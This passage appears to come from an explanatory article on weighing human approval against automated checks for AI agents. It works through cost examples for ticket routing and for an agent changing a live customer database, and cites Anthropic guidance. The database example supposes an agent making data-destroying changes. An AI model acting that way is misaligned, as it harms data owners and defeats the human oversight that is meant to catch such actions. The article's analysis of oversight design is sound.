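2. Measure the error rate on recent real cases, with serious errors counted separately.
3. Measure the catch rate of the present reviewers, and of the proposed alternative, on the same errors and under a normal workload.
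4. Check whether reviewers have enough time for everything they receive. If they don't, slow the software down, add reviewers or send them less, because a catch rate measured without time pressure won't hold.
5. Drop approval if the alternative lets through less harm, or if the review it saves is worth more than the extra harm. Don't accept extra harm just to save time where people could be seriously injured.

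The rule compares whole arrangements, including the people in them. *READY or Not* (2026) takes the same approach to AI agents in companies. It evaluates an agent together with its human review path, judging the combination by its reliability, oversight and cost.

If software routes 2,000 IT support requests a day and sends 5% to the wrong team, and each mistake costs €5 in delay, the errors cost €500 a day. Having reviewers approve every choice, at 30 seconds each and €60 an hour, would take nearly 17 hours and cost €1,000 a day. If they caught 80% of the errors, they would save only €400.

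Suppose instead that the software refers the 200 requests it is least confident about for review, and these include half of the errors. The review costs €100 and saves €200. The company could check a random sample each month to see whether the error rate has changed. Approving every output makes no sense here, since a mistake usually costs little and the wrong team can pass the request on. Reports of security breaches are an exception because a delay could be expensive, so the software should send any possible breach report straight to a person.

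Suppose an agent changes a company's live customer database 20 times a week, and one change in 200 would destroy data, at a cost of €500,000. Without any check, the expected loss is €2,500 per change. A classifier that misses 17% of the dangerous changes reduces this to €425. Having an engineer then review each change for 15 minutes costs €15 per change. If the engineer catches 39% of what the classifier misses, the review saves about €166. If the engineer catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did on such commands, it still saves about €21. The 20 reviews take five hours a week, so one engineer has time to do them properly.

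This company should use the classifier and keep human approval, in line with Anthropic's advice on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. In every mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before certain deletions of critical folders, unless the user has switched off both the general checks and that specific prompt.

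The answer could change if the company made its errors easier to reverse. With a recent backup that staff have practised restoring, a destructive change might cost €5,000 instead of €500,000. The expected loss after the classifier would then be about €4 per change, less than the €15 the engineer's review costs.
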